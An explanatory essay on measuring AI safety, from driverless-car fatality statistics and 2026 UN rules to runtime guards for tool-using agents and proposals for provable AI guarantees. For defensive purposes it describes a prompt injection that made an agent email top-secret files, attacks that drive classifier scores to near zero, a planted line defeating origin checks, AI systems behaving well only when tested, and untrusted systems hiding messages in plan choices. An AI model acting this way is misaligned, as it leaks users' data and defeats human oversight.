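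To demonstrate it from driving alone, a company needs a lot of driving. If deaths occur independently, the cargo drone's formula for failure-free samples also works for hours of driving. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, the cars must drive without a death for

`T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours`.

A fleet of 1,500 cars that each drive 12 hours a day would take about four and a half years to drive the required hours. A single death raises the requirement to 47 million hours. 1,500 is also the most vehicles of one type that a manufacturer could register per year under the EU's small-series scheme, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which is a step towards lifting that limit for automated parking.

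Such a test also fails many cars that meet the limit. A car with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death. Even a car with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about a quarter of the time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to argue for RSS. They estimate that human driving causes 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, believe that society will demand 10⁻⁹ from machines, and calculate that demonstrating this lower rate would take on the order of 30 billion miles of driving. Those miles would have to be driven again after every change to the planning software. They might also be easy miles on empty roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider road testing useful, but not proof that the car makes safe decisions.

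RSS still needs statistics, because the car has to see the vehicle in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on independent sensing systems and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to reach a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose each of two systems misses something important in one hour out of 30,000. If they fail independently, both miss it in about one hour out of 900 million, and showing the rate for each system takes only 90,000 hours. But if fog or low sun blinds the second system in 1% of the hours in which the first one fails, both fail in one hour out of 3 million. That is 300 times as often, and 90,000 hours of data would probably not reveal it.

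The EU figure has problems as a limit. It is a rate per hour, so a shuttle that meets it at 20 km/h may cause five times as many deaths per kilometre as a car that meets it at 100 km/h. It is an average over all kinds of vehicles and roads, and it includes bad drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that people involved in fatal accidents do not represent the competent and careful driver. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths per hour as drivers in general, a limit based on them would be 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the test would take 60 million hours. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, wanted the regulation to demand better safety than current accident data show, and to count serious injuries as well as deaths. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them would take fewer hours.

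A death rate also gives a designer little information about what to fix. When a car breaks the RSS rule, the record shows whether the gap was too short, the brakes were too weak or the front car's braking was outside the assumption. The remedy may be a longer gap, a lower speed or a narrower domain. A count of two deaths instead of one may indicate a problem, but investigators have to find the cause. However, the count includes deaths from causes that nobody thought to model.

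### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among the supporters. The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles differently. Both require the manufacturer to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or assessor reviews the argument, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

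The argument is a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. The manufacturer must describe the ODD, test on tracks, on roads and in simulation, and keep monitoring the cars after approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a requirement from the draft of one text that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means automated driving system. RSS expresses the same requirement as a formula with stated assumptions. The draft contained no quantitative performance requirements.

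The UN's guidance leaves open how to measure a competent and careful driver. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept and lets manufacturers explain how they apply it, with no presumption that any one approach is better. This lets a manufacturer combine a proved rule with a measured rate, which is probably wise. But two authorities could also accept quite different levels of risk for the same car without having to record those levels.

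### Proving part and sampling the rest

In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose combining the two approaches in one calculation. They argue that nobody can prove a self-driving car safe in every situation, and that simulation alone can badly underestimate the risk. They would divide all situations into a region Ω, where formal methods prove that the car never fails, and the rest, where engineers use statistics to show that the remaining risk is below a threshold θ. The engineers then improve the car and lower θ step by step.

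Suppose θ is the EU's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and the verified region covers 99% of driving time. All deaths then have to come from the other 1%, where the car can have a rate of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing this takes 300,000 hours in those situations instead of 30 million hours overall. In ordinary traffic, it would still take 30 million hours of driving to encounter 300,000 hours of unverified situations. Testing is shorter only if engineers can seek out such situations or simulate them.

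If they simulate them, the result has to allow for the simulator's errors. He and colleagues prove that the risk is below the threshold if

`simulated rate + sampling error + car error + surroundings error < θ`.

The sampling error comes from running a limited number of simulations. The car error is the difference in risk between the simulated car and the real one, and the surroundings error is the difference in risk caused by simulating the roads, weather and people. Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error. If the simulated rate is 4 × 10⁻⁸, the sampling error is 1 × 10⁻⁸, and the car and surroundings errors are 2 × 10⁻⁸ each, the total is 9 × 10⁻⁸ and the car passes. If the surroundings error rises to 4 × 10⁻⁸, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the car fails.

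The surroundings error is probably the hardest to bound, for a reason Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already described. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. Engineers then change the policy, and with probability 10⁻⁸ the new one does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If nobody modelled how people react to it, the simulator will not show the crash, however accurate it was for the old policy. A paper by He and colleagues suggests ways to estimate such errors, but it offers a plan and does not present a car that has passed.

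Finding Ω is also difficult. A larger Ω leaves less to sample, but proofs get harder as the description gets more detailed, and He and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying it may leave out some rare cases. RSS could supply part of Ω, such as all situations in which the car follows another on a dry road at a safe distance. A front car that brakes harder than b_f would then fall outside Ω, and engineers would have to estimate how often that happens. This improves on RSS alone, which assigns responsibility when an assumption is violated but doesn't estimate how many people get hurt.

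### Moving to another city

Suppose a car causes 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour in suburbs and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in a dense centre. In a city where it spends 90% of its time in suburbs and the rest in the centre, its overall rate is 0.95 × 10⁻⁷, just within the EU figure. In a city where it splits its time equally between the two, the rate is 2.75 × 10⁻⁷. Ciuffo and colleagues account for such differences by letting manufacturers derive a separate threshold for each use and domain, including the country.

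Detecting the change from deaths would be slow, because a fleet of 200 cars driving 12 hours a day in the second city would take about four years on average to cause the first one. If injuries that need medical treatment were a hundred times as common as deaths, the first would come after about two weeks on average. EU manufacturers must notify authorities of such injuries without delay, so an authority that compares cities could act long before there were enough deaths to estimate a rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues caution that near misses may not predict accidents in rare, difficult cases, and the same could be true of minor injuries.

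The RSS formula applies in any city, but a car that moves from a flat, dry city to one with steep, wet streets needs new input values for braking, and perhaps for how other people drive. In the calculation by He and colleagues, the move changes the surroundings error and possibly the share of driving inside Ω.

Recent experience with driverless taxis suggests that neither kind of limit covers some failures. Waymo opened its service in Austin in 2025, after operating in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. By the end of the year, the local school district had reported about twenty cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and the company had recalled its software to fix the problem. Nobody died, so the cases would not count towards a fatality rate, and keeping a safe following distance does not stop a car from passing a bus. The specification the cars broke was a traffic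 law, and the EU regulation also requires automated cars to obey traffic laws.

A car's context can also change while it stays in the same city. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic. Stopping is the standard response when an automated car leaves its ODD, and it is usually sensible for a single car. But dozens of cars stopped at the same junctions can delay an ambulance, and an analysis of one car at a time does not include that risk.

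## Software agents that handle confidential data

A software agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading files, searching a mailbox or sending email. Its context is the tools and data an organisation connects to it, which can differ more between organisations than roads do between cities. The same model may handle contracts at a law firm and patient records at a hospital. Both organisations would want the rule "do not send confidential data outside".

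Software agents often disclose confidential data. The data security company Cyberhaven found that agents did so in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, but a small academic experiment found the same weakness. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise an external document containing a hidden instruction to email top-secret files to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent's prompt included a warning against leaking data, but the agent sent the files in all five trials.

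Palumbo and colleagues then put the rule into FORGE, a separate program that checks each tool call before it runs. With FORGE, the agent leaked nothing in any trial and still completed every harmless task.

FORGE works with facts that are either true or false, such as whether a file carries a top-secret label. Other facts are harder to establish and need a judgement, such as whether a message that mentions only a project's codename concerns a particular client. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), for example, makes a separate call to a language model to decide whether a text is unrelated to protected records and can be sent, and that decision may be wrong.

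### Rules in Datalog

Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Two rules are enough to protect a client:

`Client(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Client(y).`

`Deny(x) :- ExternalSend(x), Client(x).`

The sign `:-` means "holds if" and the comma between conditions means "and". Under the first rule, anything that depends on client material is client material too. The rule applies repeatedly, so it also covers a summary of a translation of a client's message. The second rule blocks any message containing client material from being sent to an outsider.

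FORGE records which earlier events could have influenced each step. Nobody can tell which parts of its input a language model used, so FORGE treats each output as dependent on every message in that input. This cautious approach sometimes blocks a harmless email.

FORGE blocks every action that the rules deny, provided that every relevant action passes through it and the recorded facts are correct. A classifier that predicts whether a message concerns the client will sometimes be wrong, so the recorded facts will not always be correct.

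### Three messages about a client

Suppose an agent tries to send an outsider an email that draws on three messages. A classifier gives each message a 0.3 probability of mentioning the client. A guard that accepts only true-or-false facts has to apply a cut-off to these probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flags none of the messages and lets the email go.

The probability that at least one message mentions the client is much higher than 0.3 if the messages are independent:

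`1 − 0.7³ = 0.657`

They may not be independent. If all three use the same codename, then either all of them concern the client or none does, and the probability that any does is only 0.3. If they are quotes from three different suppliers, at most one of which is the client, the probabilities add up to 0.9.

| How many messages mention the client | Never two at once | Independent | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
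| None | 0.1 | 0.343 | 0.7 |
| Exactly one | 0.9 | 0.441 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 0.189 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0.027 | 0.3 |
| At least one | 0.9 | 0.657 | 0.3 |

If the organisation accepts a risk of up to 0.7, a guard that assumes independence allows the email, while one that assumes the worst case blocks it. The classifier's three scores are the same in every column, so they are not enough to determine which guard is right.

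*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) assumes the worst case unless there is information about how errors are related. Assuming that errors are independent can be badly wrong when an agent uses the same tool twice. If a redaction tool misses confidential data with probability 0.1, two independent passes would both miss it with probability 0.01. But a tool that misses an unusual account number the first time will probably miss it again, so the probability of two misses may still be 0.1.

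### The exact worst case

The worst case is the answer to a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. A "world" here is one complete assignment of true or false to every fact, so three messages give eight worlds. The program chooses a probability for each world under these constraints:

- The probabilities are not negative and add up to 1.
- The worlds in which the first message mentions the client have a total probability of 0.3, and likewise for the other two messages.
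- Any world that contradicts the Datalog rules has probability zero.

It then maximises the total probability of the worlds in which the email contains client material. For the three messages, this gives the first column of the table, with a maximum of 0.9. If the classifier gives a range instead of a single number, the range becomes the constraint.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues apply this to an agent that redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to a supplier. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive. If the facts are independent, the probability is

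`0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272`.

In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive and never when B is, so the probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A guard that blocks at 0.3 or above stops the file only if it uses this worst-case probability.

The calculation also suggests a remedy not discussed in the study, which is for the agent to merge the two files before redacting. The outgoing file is then sensitive only if the redaction fails. This lowers the worst-case probability from 0.300 to 0.1 without any new tool, as long as the redaction works equally well on the longer file. If a guard reported only "blocked", the user would have to find this remedy by trial and error.

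### A bound fast enough to use

The number of worlds doubles with each added fact. Thirty facts give more than a billion worlds, too many to consider before each email. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a relaxation, a smaller problem whose maximum is never below the true one. It keeps only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is both true. For thirty facts, that is 496 numbers, including a constant. The researchers first rewrite the rules so that each derived fact depends on at most two others, which lets them express every rule using these numbers.

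The numbers must also satisfy a condition that holds for every real probability distribution, which is roughly that no weighted sum of the facts has a negative variance. The true worst case satisfies this condition, so the relaxed maximum is at least as high. It can be too high, because some sets of numbers satisfy the condition without belonging to any distribution. With only the constraints printed in the study, the bound for the two files is about 0.50 instead of 0.300, because those constraints allow some combinations of two facts to have a negative probability. Ruling that out brings the bound back to 0.300. The software presumably does something similar, since its reported bounds are tight.

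Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the relaxation on 197 recorded agent runs from Intercode, a collection of command-line tasks, and 377 from ATBench, a collection of runs with various tools. They left out the larger cases, in which the exact answer takes too long to compute. The table gives results for a limit of 0.5. An action counts as risky if its exact worst-case probability exceeds the limit.

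| Method | Risky actions blocked, Intercode | Blocks that were justified, Intercode | Risky actions blocked, ATBench | Blocks that were justified, ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on each fact | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Simulation assuming independence | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Relaxation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025) describes Praline, an earlier system for correlated facts that also gives safe bounds. Praline took an average of 1.0 seconds on Intercode and 7.2 on ATBench, while the relaxation took 0.22 and 0.30. When Praline reached its 15-second limit, it fell back on looser bounds and blocked some actions needlessly. On a third set of tasks, about leaks from cryptographic software, neither system made errors, and Praline was faster (0.33 seconds against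 1.9).

These percentages are weaker evidence about leaks than they seem. The researchers generated the input probabilities for the agent tasks at random and compared each decision with the exact worst case, not with what the files contained. If three messages share a codename, the true probability that they concern the client is 0.3. The test would count blocking the email as justified, although seven in ten such emails are harmless. The experiment shows that the relaxation is fast and closely matches the exact calculation on small cases.

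An organisation that knows something about the dependence can add it as a constraint. It might know, for example, that files in the same folder tend to be sensitive together. When the researchers specified that all input files were positively correlated and set the limit at 0.2, 98.2% of the relaxation's blocks were justified, compared with only 60.6% of the blocks based on independence. However, such constraints have to be strong to make a difference. For the three messages, knowing only that each pair is positively correlated lowers the worst case from 0.9 to 0.72, so a guard with a limit of 0.7 still blocks the email.

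### Predicting an unsafe run

In *ProbGuard* (formerly Pro2Guard), Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) learn a Markov chain from recorded runs of an agent and use it to predict whether what the agent does next will lead to trouble. They tested it on simulated household tasks and a self-driving car, but not on confidential data.

In one of their examples, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three yes-or-no facts describe each state: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. The researchers count how often the robot moves from one state to another. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 0.17. In the simplified TaxiNet model, an event missing from the records got a probability of zero. The researchers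 avoid this by adding one to the count of every physically possible transition.

During operation, PRISM computes the probability that the robot will stay safe from its current state onward. If that probability falls below a chosen limit, ProbGuard either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning includes the rule at risk, the current state and the transition likely to lead to a violation, so the agent has a chance to, for example, turn off the stove before leaving.

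The last column of this table divides the fall in completed tasks by the fall in unsafe outcomes.

| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed | Tasks lost per unsafe outcome prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
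| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

Warning the agent loses far fewer tasks for each unsafe outcome prevented than stopping it at the same limit, but allows more than five times as many unsafe outcomes. A sensible design might warn an office agent while it is reading files and block it when it tries to send one.

ProbGuard and the Datalog guard would catch different failures. ProbGuard could detect that an agent often emails an outsider after reading a stranger's document and then opening the client folder, and it could intervene before the agent writes the email. It would not determine whether that particular email contains anything confidential. The Datalog guard traces the email's contents back to their sources, but it acts only when the agent is about to send the email.

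ProbGuard's predictions are based on little data. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, but they calculate that household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the predicted probability is off by at most 0.1. In their driving tests, stricter limits caused more false alarms. When they required a probability of staying safe of at least 0.3, ProbGuard gave no false alarms on safe drives. At 0.5 it gave them on 75% of safe drives, and at 0.7 on all of them.

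*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, found no probabilistic method other than ProbGuard among the studies it included. It suggests extending ProbGuard to requirements such as a probability below 0.01 that an agent reads data without first logging in.

### Miscalibrated classifiers and deliberate attacks

A classifier is calibrated if about 30% of the messages it scores at 0.3 mention the client. The worst-case bound allows for any dependence between the messages, but it assumes the scores are correct. If the true probability is 0.5 for each message, the worst case is 1.0, not 0.9.

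When a tool has a fixed failure rate, Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend estimating that rate from labelled examples and using the upper end of the confidence interval. If the redaction tool fails on 10 of 100 test files, its failure rate is at most 0.164 with 95% confidence, and the worst case for the two files rises from 0.300 to 0.364. This method works as long as the test files resemble the organisation's own.

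Scores often become less reliable on unfamiliar data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) used 13 unseen datasets to test models that estimate whether a security filter has made the right decision. Even the best model's average confidence differed from its accuracy by about 0.21. An organisation that added this much to each of the three scores as a precaution would get a worst case of 1.0 and block the email under any limit. Accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests in which some of the most accurate filters gave less reliable probabilities than a rival.

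Deliberate attacks are a harder problem. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports on a detector of prompt injection that looked well calibrated, with an average error of 0.062 over all inputs, but had an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. Harmless inputs were far more common in the test, so the average barely reflected these failures. The attacks the detector missed received scores close to zero. If an attacker can make each of the three messages score 0.01, the worst-case bound is 0.03, whatever the messages contain.

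Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change the tools' error rates, either because the tools receive only trusted inputs or because they resist manipulation. They leave others to test this assumption. It is a large assumption for an agent that reads email from strangers, who could write messages designed to cause errors. TaxiNet's error rates also changed, but because of the light rather than an attacker.

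A rule can rely on where data came from rather than on its content, because the origin is harder to disguise. But the record of origins also needs protection. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that a single planted line defeated a simple check of origins in at least 94% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by accepting an origin only from the lookup that produced the data.

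### New tools

The Datalog guard needs a description of what each tool does to confidential data. Copying a file passes on its sensitivity, merging two files combines theirs, and redaction removes it unless the tool fails. An organisation that connects a new tool has to describe it in the same way. This is easy for a copy command but impossible in advance for a script that the agent writes during the task, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. ProbGuard has a similar problem, because runs recorded before a tool was added contain no information about how the agent will use it.

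Rules can be written to work with any tools, but their results vary widely. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five, such as "no payment without earlier approval", and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a collection of office tasks with and without attacks. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs overall. They flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs with banking tools, but only 16.5% and 11.1% with travel tools. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every payment, including those the customer had asked for. An organisation would have to test such rules with its own tools and record approvals before relying on them.

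### The cost in completed tasks

Palumbo and colleagues measured how much blocking hindered an agent by running it on AgentDojo under different sets of rules. In every case, the agent also used AgentDojo's own defence, which repeats the user's request after each tool result.

| Rules | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No further defence | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Only tools chosen to fit the request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
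| FORGE, checking the origin of each action's details | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, blocking important actions after any untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The strictest rules stop only slightly more attacks than the rules in the row above, and nearly halve the number of completed tasks.

Whether even the milder FORGE rules are worth using depends on how common attacks are. If one task in a thousand contains an attack, then over 100,000 tasks these rules prevent about 13 successful attacks and leave about 21,000 more harmless tasks unfinished. That could be a good trade for an agent with access to patient records and a very bad one for an agent that books meeting rooms.

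Blocking forbidden actions can also help an agent finish its work. In a simulation of airline customer service, where following the airline's rules was part of the job, FORGE raised the share of tasks done correctly from 74.7% to 81.5%. It gave a reason for each refusal, and the agent could then try a permitted action.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that rules which track confidential data cause greater losses as a task involves more tool calls. The worst-case bound increases these losses because it adds the probabilities together. If an agent reads 100 messages, each with a probability of 0.01 of mentioning the client, the bound puts the probability that it has read a mention of the client at 1.0, compared with 0.634 if the messages are independent. The Concorde regulator also added the probabilities of its hundred failure conditions,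 but they were small enough for the sum to stay useful.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests using labels that record how much confidential information an output carries, rather than just whether it carries any, and asking a person to approve difficult cases. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also consider asking the user when the calculation takes too long, but warn that people tire of approving requests.

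The organisation still has to choose the limit. The experiments by Solko-Breslin and colleagues use limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which are convenient for comparing methods but very high for confidential data. With a limit of 0.01, each of the three messages could have an error probability of at most 0.0033. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 900 test messages without a mistake. If the agent sends 1,000 emails a day, a limit of 0.01 on each one still permits an average of up to ten leaks a day.

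## Proposed guarantees for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model comes with no list of uses, unlike an office agent, which has known tools and rules such as "do not send confidential data outside". The same model may write code for a bank and help a student with chemistry on the same day. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless want the developers of the most capable systems to supply quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do.

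They do not think tests alone can provide such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. A test result also holds only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but human drivers may later learn to bully it. An AI system that can recognise a test is a worse problem, because it could behave well only when tested.

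They use bridges as a historical comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers developed a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has the same three parts as the analysis of the toy drone. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification in the world model.

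The world model for a general-purpose AI system has to cover much more than the drone's. The drone's designer had to model only five intersections and a robot. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. For a system that gives medical or financial advice, the model would have to include the people who act on that advice.

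Without a world model, a verifier can check only the system's outputs. It could prove, for example, that an AI system in charge of a dam never opens the gates more than halfway. To prove that nobody downstream gets flooded, the verifier needs a model of the river.

The strongest form of certificate is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker form is an upper limit on the probability of a violation, like the drone's. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a limit that approaches the correct value with more computing time. Such an estimate is much easier to obtain, but a regulator who receives it may not know how far off it still is.

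Defenders of the proposal usually imagine a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world. However complicated or untrustworthy the AI system is, it has to submit each plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is far easier than finding it, and lets the plan go ahead only if the proof is valid.

An untrusted system could still hide a message in its choice of plan. If a million plans all meet the specification, the choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information. Defenders therefore suggest asking for a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct, so the system can only give that answer or decline. Few practical problems have a unique answer, but a designer can limit how many answers the system may choose from.

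### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. One part of the programme was to build mathematical tools for modelling and verification, and another was to fund the machine learning needed to use them.

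ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme, according to the programme's leadership in an interview published by ARIA (2025). It planned to broaden the tools, originally meant for controlling physical systems such as power grids, so that they could also verify software and hardware.

The programme's plan changed in May 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the rapid advance of frontier AI as the reason and says that the programme will now apply its tools to cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million for each "blue team" and £2–3 million for a "red team" that tries to break in. Applications had a cut-off on 31 October.

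Keystone, one of the funded projects, involves Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Keystone will build software that serves language models to users, with machine-checked proofs that the software works correctly. Such software may handle queries from several customers on one chip, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another.

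Proving that is useful, but it concerns the software around the language model, and a perfectly isolated server can still deliver a harmful answer. The programme has moved towards problems that engineers already know how to specify. This is probably sensible, and it also suggests that the original goal is hard.

### When experts disagree about the model

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. They want it to handle uncertainty that no single probability captures, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

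Suppose an AI system reroutes electricity around a grid, and the operator will accept a probability of at most 0.01 that a rerouting causes a blackout. Engineers have two models of the grid. The first puts the probability at 0.0001 and the second at 0.02. If they give the first model a weight of 90% and the second 10%, the average is

`0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0021`,

which is well within the limit. In the worst case the second model is right, the probability is 0.02, and the system breaks the limit.

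The average stays within the limit until the second model's weight reaches about 50%. An operator who trusts the weights, perhaps because both models have a long record of predictions, can reasonably use the average. If the 90% is a guess, so is the average. The engineers may agree only that the second model should have a weight between 10% and 60%. The average then lies between 0.0021 and 0.0120, and a cautious operator uses the upper figure and rejects the system.

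The worst case needs no weights, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever adds the most pessimistic model. Suppose someone proposes a third model in which half of all reroutings cause a blackout, and nobody gives it a weight above 1%. The average rises only to 0.0071, but the worst case rises to 0.5. An operator who uses the worst case therefore needs a rule for excluding models.

### A bound when the true model is unknown

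Yoshua Bengio and colleagues derive such a rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Each model starts with a weight. After each observation, a computer multiplies that weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1, which reduces the weights of models that predicted badly.

The true model can also lose weight through bad luck, but it is unlikely to lose much. If it starts with weight w, the probability that its weight ever falls to δ × w or below is at most δ. This is because the reciprocal of its weight, which starts at 1/w, does not increase on average when the true model generates the data. A positive quantity that does not increase on average has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold.

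So an analyst who keeps every model with a weight of at least δ × w keeps the true one too, with probability at least 1 − δ. It follows that

`P(harm | true model) ≤ highest P(harm | M) among models M with weight ≥ δ × w`.

In the grid example, let δ be 0.01 and assume the true model started with a weight of at least 0.1. The analyst keeps every model whose weight is 0.001 or more. At first that includes the pessimistic model, so the bound is 0.02 and the AI system is not allowed to reroute anything. Each rerouting without a blackout lowers the pessimistic model's weight by about 2%. After 235 such reroutings in a row, the weight drops below 0.001, the bound falls to 0.0001, and the system is allowed to start work.

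The engineers would need another way to obtain the 235 reroutings, because a guard that enforced the bound would have blocked all of them. Human operators could carry them out, or the engineers could use old records.

The bound does not need independent observations, which is an advantage over the sampling bounds for the cargo drone because an AI system's actions change what it observes next. It assumes that the true model is on the list and that a computer can calculate the weights, which is hard when there are too many models to go through one by one. It also assumes that each model can give a probability of harm, so someone still has to define harm.

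The analyst doesn't know which model is true, so has to assume a minimum for its starting weight. If the analyst lowers that minimum from one in ten to one in a billion, the engineers need only about five times as many reroutings without a blackout, 1,151 instead of 235.

A model is much harder to rule out when it agrees with the other models about everything observed so far. Suppose that in one model the AI system is harmless on an ordinary day but causes a blackout whenever a heatwave coincides with a cyberattack. Uneventful reroutings in spring do not lower this model's weight relative to the others. The same is true of a model in which the system behaves well only during testing. Unless the analyst gives such a model a negligible weight from the start, which needs a justification, the bound stays high in the situations that worry people most.

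### The dispute over feasibility

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a widely discussed critique, contrasts the proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues hope for with the numerical models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in buildings and bridges. It points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which such proofs could start.

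Defenders reply that a world model has to be correct but need not be exact. A model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. They call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can happen, plus some things that cannot. They also cite a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three extra springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. The defenders admit that nobody proved a limit on the error of those springs. The robot is therefore evidence that rough models can be useful, but not that they can support a guarantee.

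The reply is right in principle, but caution has drawbacks even in small models, as the 727-metre gap between cars and the cargo drone's merged intervals showed. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can build a model of an economy or a human mind that is cautious enough to be true but precise enough to permit at least some action, and neither side has demonstrated its answer.

The critique's other objection is that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail for a proof. This seems weaker, because only exact predictions need exact starting conditions. A model can work with ranges instead, and the proofs for ACAS X and for safe following distances already cover ranges of speeds and positions.

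The two sides disagree most about biology. The critique argues that a provably safe DNA synthesis machine is probably impossible, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating the whole body, molecule by molecule. One reply is that a machine could check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and refuse to make the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. The defenders accept that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The check would also depend on a model of how proteins bind, and that model would need its own guarantee.

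A more modest reply is to have a board of experts list the permitted sequences and to prove that the machine makes nothing else. This avoids the need for a proof about biology. The experts make the difficult decision about which sequences to permit, and the proof ensures that an AI system cannot bypass it.

Harm done at a distance poses a similar problem. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but it is far harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests. The proof would need a description of that database, including the fault. Some defenders of the proposed guarantees answer that they mainly want to prove the database secure against any such requests. That would be valuable, but it would protect particular targets without certifying the AI system.

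Defenders also point out that a guarantee can cover a short period. If a simpler backup controller can always take over from the AI controller, it is enough to prove that the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover for the next couple of steps, rather than the next ten years. This works well for a power grid, but it would not work for publishing a file or releasing a virus, which no backup can undo.

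Defenders of the method say that the specification needs only a conservative description of the states that a system must not enter in one setting, not a definition of everything people value. They recommend the method for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and do not propose it for chatbots because language is too open-ended.

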